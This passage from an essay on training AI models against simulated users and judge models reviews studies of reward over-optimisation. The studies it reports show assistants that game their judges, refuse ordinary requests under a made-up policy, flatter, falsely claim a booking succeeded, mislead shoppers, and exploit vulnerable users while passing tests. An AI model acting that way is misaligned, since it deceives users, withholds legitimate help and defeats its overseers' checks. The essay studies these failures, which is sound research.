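Several of these difficulties come from treating a value as a kind of preference. Ahmed and colleagues object to this in their review of alignment research, building on Tan Zhi-Xuan's critique of the "preferentist paradigm". They argue that this view risks reducing complex ideas, which depend on people's culture and circumstances, to choices between two options. Alignment then becomes maximising a score, with little attention to how those values fit into people's lives.

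A defender of preferences could reply that a ranking of outcomes can, in principle, include anything people care about. If Ana values honesty, she will rank outcomes in which people are honest above similar ones in which they aren't. Enough comparisons can reveal this, but only if some are between options that differ in honesty and in nothing else that matters to her. Otherwise the data will have the same defect as the choices in the *Deep Value Benchmark*, where the value and the surface feature always appeared together.

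Choices also can't reveal a value that none of the options respects. Suppose Chloe asks an assistant to help find a care home for her father, who badly wants to stay in his own house. The assistant offers two homes, and she picks the cheaper one. The reward model learns from her choice that price matters, but it learns nothing about her father's independence, because neither home would have preserved it. If asked why she chose that home, Chloe would probably have said that these were the wrong options to compare.

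Ahmed and colleagues worry that replacing human annotators with AI could close off other ways for people to contest the values built into a model. A developer could ask a simulated Chloe for her reasons as well as her choice, and the answer might well mention her father. But the answer would only predict her objections, and the developer would have to ask the real Chloe to check it.

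## What happens when a simulated person supplies the reward?

A forecaster can have an excellent record despite a few terrible predictions, but such errors matter more when a simulated person supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning moves an assistant towards the replies that score highest, and these are likely to include replies that the simulated person badly overrates.

### One bad reply in a thousand

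Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a business plan is sound, and the assistant can give any of 1,000 replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the true values of 999 of them are spread evenly from 10 to 90. The best of these, worth 90, is an honest list of the plan's problems. The remaining reply, worth 0, calls the plan brilliant and urges the user to put their savings into it. A simulated user scores the 999 replies correctly but gives the flattering one 95.

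If every reply is equally common in the test data, the simulated user's average error is 95/1,000, or 0.095 points. Its scores correlate at 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4's forecasts in the *Nature* study. Yet an assistant trained to get the highest possible score will send the flattering reply every time. The assistant's regret is 90 points, the maximum possible in this example.

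Training can find this reply without any insight into the simulated user. If the assistant starts out giving every reply equally often, and training samples 64 replies at each step, the flattering one will turn up about once every 16 steps. Whenever it does, it gets the top score, which makes it more likely to turn up again.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps only if it is large enough compared with the error. In the case least favourable to the flattering reply, all the other replies score 90. Training then raises the flattering reply's probability from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent if β is 1, and to 96 per cent if β is 0.5. The probability would also reach 96 per cent with β at 1 if the simulated user gave the flattering reply 100 instead of 95.

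Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error–regret mismatch, meaning that the reward model has a low average error on its data but the policy that maximises its scores has high regret. They first proved that if the data include every possible action in every situation, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the example, the flattering reply can match the score of the best reply only if the errors on the two add up to at least 90 points. Each reply makes up a thousandth of the data, so the average error must be at least 0.09. A simulated user with a lower average error cannot put the flattering reply first.

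The error that the guarantee allows shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action in the data. If the flattering reply made up one in a million test replies, the average error would have to be below 0.00009 points. A language model can write so many different replies that most are far rarer than that, so in practice a developer could not train a reward model accurately enough.

Their other main result is that, for a fixed level of error that the developer will accept, a reward model can stay within that error and still rank a bad policy first if the policy's outputs make up a small enough share of the data. Sometimes no choice of data avoids this. If there are 1,000 separate ways to give a bad reply, at least one of them must make up a thousandth of the data or less. An average error of about a thousandth of the reward scale then leaves room to rate that reply at the top of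 the scale instead of the bottom. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in different styles, such as other languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. The researchers proved similar results for training with the kind of penalty that language-model developers use.

These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and sees the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

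Robotics provides a real example of missing data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 rows of recordings in which the robot never fell. They were accurate on recordings left out of training. Control policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated runs, but in all 80 runs under proper physics. A simulated user trained only on conversations that went well might similarly fail to predict when a conversation would go badly.

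### Training against a fixed judge

Researchers have observed this problem in language models for several years. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the gap between a reward model's scores and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

School mathematics allows a clean test because the true reward is known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes training two small language models to solve problems. The reward was a judge model's estimate of whether each solution was right, made without seeing the correct answer. The table shows how the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model did on new problems before and after 150 training steps.

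| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Most of the wrong solutions that judges accepted were fluent. The largest of these judges accepted one that was correct except for its last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

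The judge only partly explains these results, because the smaller model made no clear progress even when Wang rewarded it for answers that really were right. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about five percentage points from that true reward but nothing detectable from any judge. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, training fooled a judge less if it had been better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start (rank correlation −0.69). A more accurate predictor therefore makes a better reward, although even the best judge here ended up accepting about half of wrong solutions.

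Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, which ran from 0 to 9, then trained assistants using the smaller judges' scores as the reward. Most assistants eventually got a 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the large model rose for a while and then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a distance penalty prevented it.

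A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to what happened in training. A judge with 14 billion parameters, given a marking guide from the large model, reached an agreement of 89.7 with the large model's scores, where 100 is perfect, but assistants still learned to exploit it. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but assistants trained against it kept getting higher scores from the large model.

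When the researchers read the responses of one of these successful assistants, they found that it refused ordinary requests, made up a policy that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. The large model gave these responses a high score. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also preferred this assistant to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. A developer who trains with one simulated person and checks the results with another could therefore find that both approve of the same useless responses.

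### The simulated user as a training partner

Simulated people can also take part in training without giving scores. A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation so an assistant can practise asking questions and responding to complaints.

Language models tend to be too easy to help when they play the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on tasks that required it to talk to a user and operate software. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of interactions with real users, but in 82 to 84 per cent when one of three leading models played the user. Developers train these models to be clear and cooperative, while real users can be vague or impatient. Models without that training were too hard to help and lowered the success rate by about 15 points.

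In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this lack of realism matters to the people who use the finished assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to role-play a person with a particular goal. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

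The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side. Each participant picked the better of two replies for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the starting assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58 per cent against the starting assistant and 57 per cent against the one trained with the role-playing model.

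In this study, two separate judge models gave the reward, not the simulated users. They scored each conversation from 0 to 10 and knew the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out. The judges and their instructions were the same for every assistant, so the difference came from how the simulated users behaved. The study is good evidence about simulated people as training partners, but it doesn't test whether their approval is a good reward.

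Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing more realistic. In one version, each conversation opened with a message from a real user. In another, the model received a persona, such as an impatient person who expects quick answers. They tested all the assistants on 1,024 real requests, and three other models graded the answers against checklists.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate over the starting assistant |
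|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 60% |
| Role-play with a persona | 57.7% | 61% |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 61.5% | 68% |

Personas closed about half the gap between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. With personas, switching to a larger, newer role-playing model with 32 billion parameters raised the share of items the assistant satisfied from 57.7 to 59.2 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7 to 64.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human messages.

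In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted experimental results from personas in a prompt. A model prompted this way can accurately predict the average effect of a message and still be a poor substitute for a user over five turns of conversation.

Fine-tuning helped most in creative writing and role-playing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The study with real people covered only writing, so it probably shows fine-tuning at its best.

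A developer could easily have missed that role-play training had failed. The next table gives the judges' scores, rescaled to 0 to 100, when assistants talked to different simulated users.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations from another period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

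The first trained assistant improved by 20 points with the role-playing user it had trained with, but people noticed no improvement. The second did just as well with that user, despite not having trained with it, and did far better than the first with the other simulated users. Testing an assistant with simulators it did not train with is much cheaper than recruiting people, and here it correctly indicated that the first assistant's improvement might not carry over to people.

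*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which an agent earned increasing reward from the simulator it trained with but performed worse with others. Making the simulated user's behaviour more varied reduced the problem. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 realistic habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents that practised with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. All nine were models, so the result doesn't establish how much real users would benefit.

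### When the simulated user gives the score

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulators that play the user and rate each reply from 1 to 5. Their experiment comes closest to having a simulated person supply the reward.

WildChat records what people typed but not how satisfied they were. The researchers therefore used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer from each conversation, including the user's next message, what the user had probably been thinking and how they would have rated the reply. This produced 238,636 annotations. Only about 15 per cent of the users' next messages contained a complaint or praise. The rest gave no explicit feedback, so Gemini's ratings in those cases were guesses. The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to produce the thoughts, the rating and the next message from the conversation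 so far.

The simulator thus learned to predict one model's ratings of how users felt. On new conversations, the correlation between its ratings and Gemini's was 0.39 for the smallest version (4 billion parameters) and 0.45 for the largest (27 billion). When Gemini itself had to play the user and rate the replies, the correlation with its original ratings was only 0.49. Those original ratings may have depended a good deal on what the user said next, which no simulator has access to in advance.

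Naous and colleagues also compared the simulators with people who had rated 909 conversations about mathematics or document writing.

| Size of model | Correlation with people's ratings, ordinary Gemma | Correlation after training on Gemini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training on Gemini's guesses helped the two smaller models predict real satisfaction, though the largest model's gain could be chance. Even the best correlation leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Correlations were generally lower for documents, at 0.27 to 0.34, than for mathematics, perhaps because satisfaction with a document depends more on taste. These figures come from comparing different conversations, so they don't show whether a simulator could predict which of two replies a particular user would prefer.

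The researchers then used the smallest simulator to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward came from the simulated user in some runs and from a separate judge with 14 billion parameters in others.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | None | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulated user | 40.5% |
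| Trained with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained with ratings | Simulated user | 41.4% |

All four assistants improved greatly, but the differences between them are too small to rank them, because a single assistant's score varied by up to a point when the researchers repeated the test. The difference in compute is clearer, as training took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations when the simulated user gave the reward, 55 per cent fewer than the 5.5 × 10¹⁹ it took with the separate judge.

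A simulated user's ratings can therefore replace a much larger judge's, at least for a small assistant and three-turn conversations. We can be less sure that people would like the resulting assistants, because no people tried them. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the checklists, and the trained simulator had learned from Gemini's ratings, so the simulator's ratings and the checklist scores could share Gemini's mistakes. Shared mistakes can't explain most of the improvement, because the role-playing simulator did nearly as well without learning from those ratings.

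Over-optimisation can also affect the simulator before it is paired with an assistant. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to write messages that a judge model could not tell from a real person's. In early runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a simulated speaker learned to score well with its judge by producing long, repetitive monologues. Rewarding suitable length led to other tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but using it for training would have cost too much.

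### Approval before and after the consequences

A perfectly accurate rating can still reward the wrong thing if the user gives it too early. In the earlier example, a tempting description of a noisy hotel raised the user's rating of a holiday plan to 85. If the simulated user rated the plan after a simulated night in the hotel, the rating might fall to 30, and the assistant would gain nothing from the description.

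*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. An assistant advises a simulated customer who can't see the full details of three products. The customer decides whether to buy, and a language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the new television lacks the required resolution. The simulated customer judges the advice only after this.

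The outcome depends on the product's real features, not on what the assistant said about them, so a lie no longer earns a higher score. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. If the simulation wrongly represented the noisy hotel as quiet, the assistant would still recommend it but would have no incentive to mislead anyone about the noise.

The researchers scored the true value of the advice as −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought something suitable, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option. When simulated customers gave immediate ratings, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true value fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the required resolution when none did. The researchers then tested two trained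 assistants with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome, so a simulation that predicted those ratings perfectly would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the assistant that served people better.

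Hindsight is most useful when the outcome is known soon and is easy to judge, as with a television purchase. Chloe might need years to find out whether she chose the right care home for her father. Hindsight also fails if the advice changes what the person likes. Someone who was talked into a gambling habit by an assistant might later approve of the advice.

Some users reward harmful behaviour that most would reject. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on approval from simulated users, some of whom sought support for harmful habits. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the users gave high ratings to an assistant that encouraged such habits. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encouraged their habits, and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard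 tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

The researchers designed these users to be easy to exploit, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real users would reward such behaviour. But it gives us reason to doubt that simulating individuals better would solve the problem of rewards based on averages. A reward that ignored individual differences would discourage the harmful behaviour, because 98 per cent of users reject it, while one that accurately predicted each user's approval would teach the assistant which users to exploit.

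### Is it safe to optimise a judge that can be fooled?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model stop behaving as its developers trained it to. Some people conclude from jailbreaks that a language model's account of human values is unsafe to optimise. If a hobbyist can find an input on which the model's judgement fails, then training, which tries a huge number of outputs and reinforces those that score well, will probably find one too.

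One reply is that describing values accurately and resisting manipulation are separate problems. A historian can give a good account of Roman values and still fall for a forged letter, and the account remains useful if someone else checks the letters. On this view, a language model could describe what people want while other parts of the system check for manipulation, and jailbreaks may become rare as developers work on them.

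So far, such checks have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues rewrote their large judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick the assistant was using, but it still gave high scores. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one task, an assistant was supposed to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. Without the filter, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, whereas with the filter it learned to talk them out of the trip instead. The filter reduced harm in some of their tests, but a model can also learn during training to get around a filter.

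The reply is more convincing if the system optimises only a little. In the business-plan example, suppose the developer skips reinforcement learning. Instead, the assistant samples several responses, and the simulated user picks the one to send.

| Replies to choose from | Chance of sending the flattering one | Average true value of the reply sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 82 |
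| 100 | 10% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 |

Having the simulated user choose among ten replies helps the real user a lot, even though the simulation badly misjudges one of them. When it chooses among 1,000, the real user would be better off with a reply picked at random. A judge that someone could fool is therefore safe for some purposes and not for others, and its accuracy on a fixed test won't show at what point it becomes unsafe.

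Asking people to judge replies during training can help reveal the simulated user's error. Before any optimisation, a developer would need about 3,000 human judgements of random replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flattering one at least once. When the simulated user is choosing each reply from 1,000 candidates, five judgements of the chosen replies give a 99 per cent chance of seeing it. The developer can then correct the simulated user and continue training, much as Christiano and colleagues did when their contractors kept comparing new clips of the robot. Later rounds may reveal other errors, so the developer has to keep asking people.

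The people who check the replies also need to be able to recognize a bad one. In the study by Liang and colleagues, shoppers rated the misleading assistant as highly as the honest one until they found out what they had bought.
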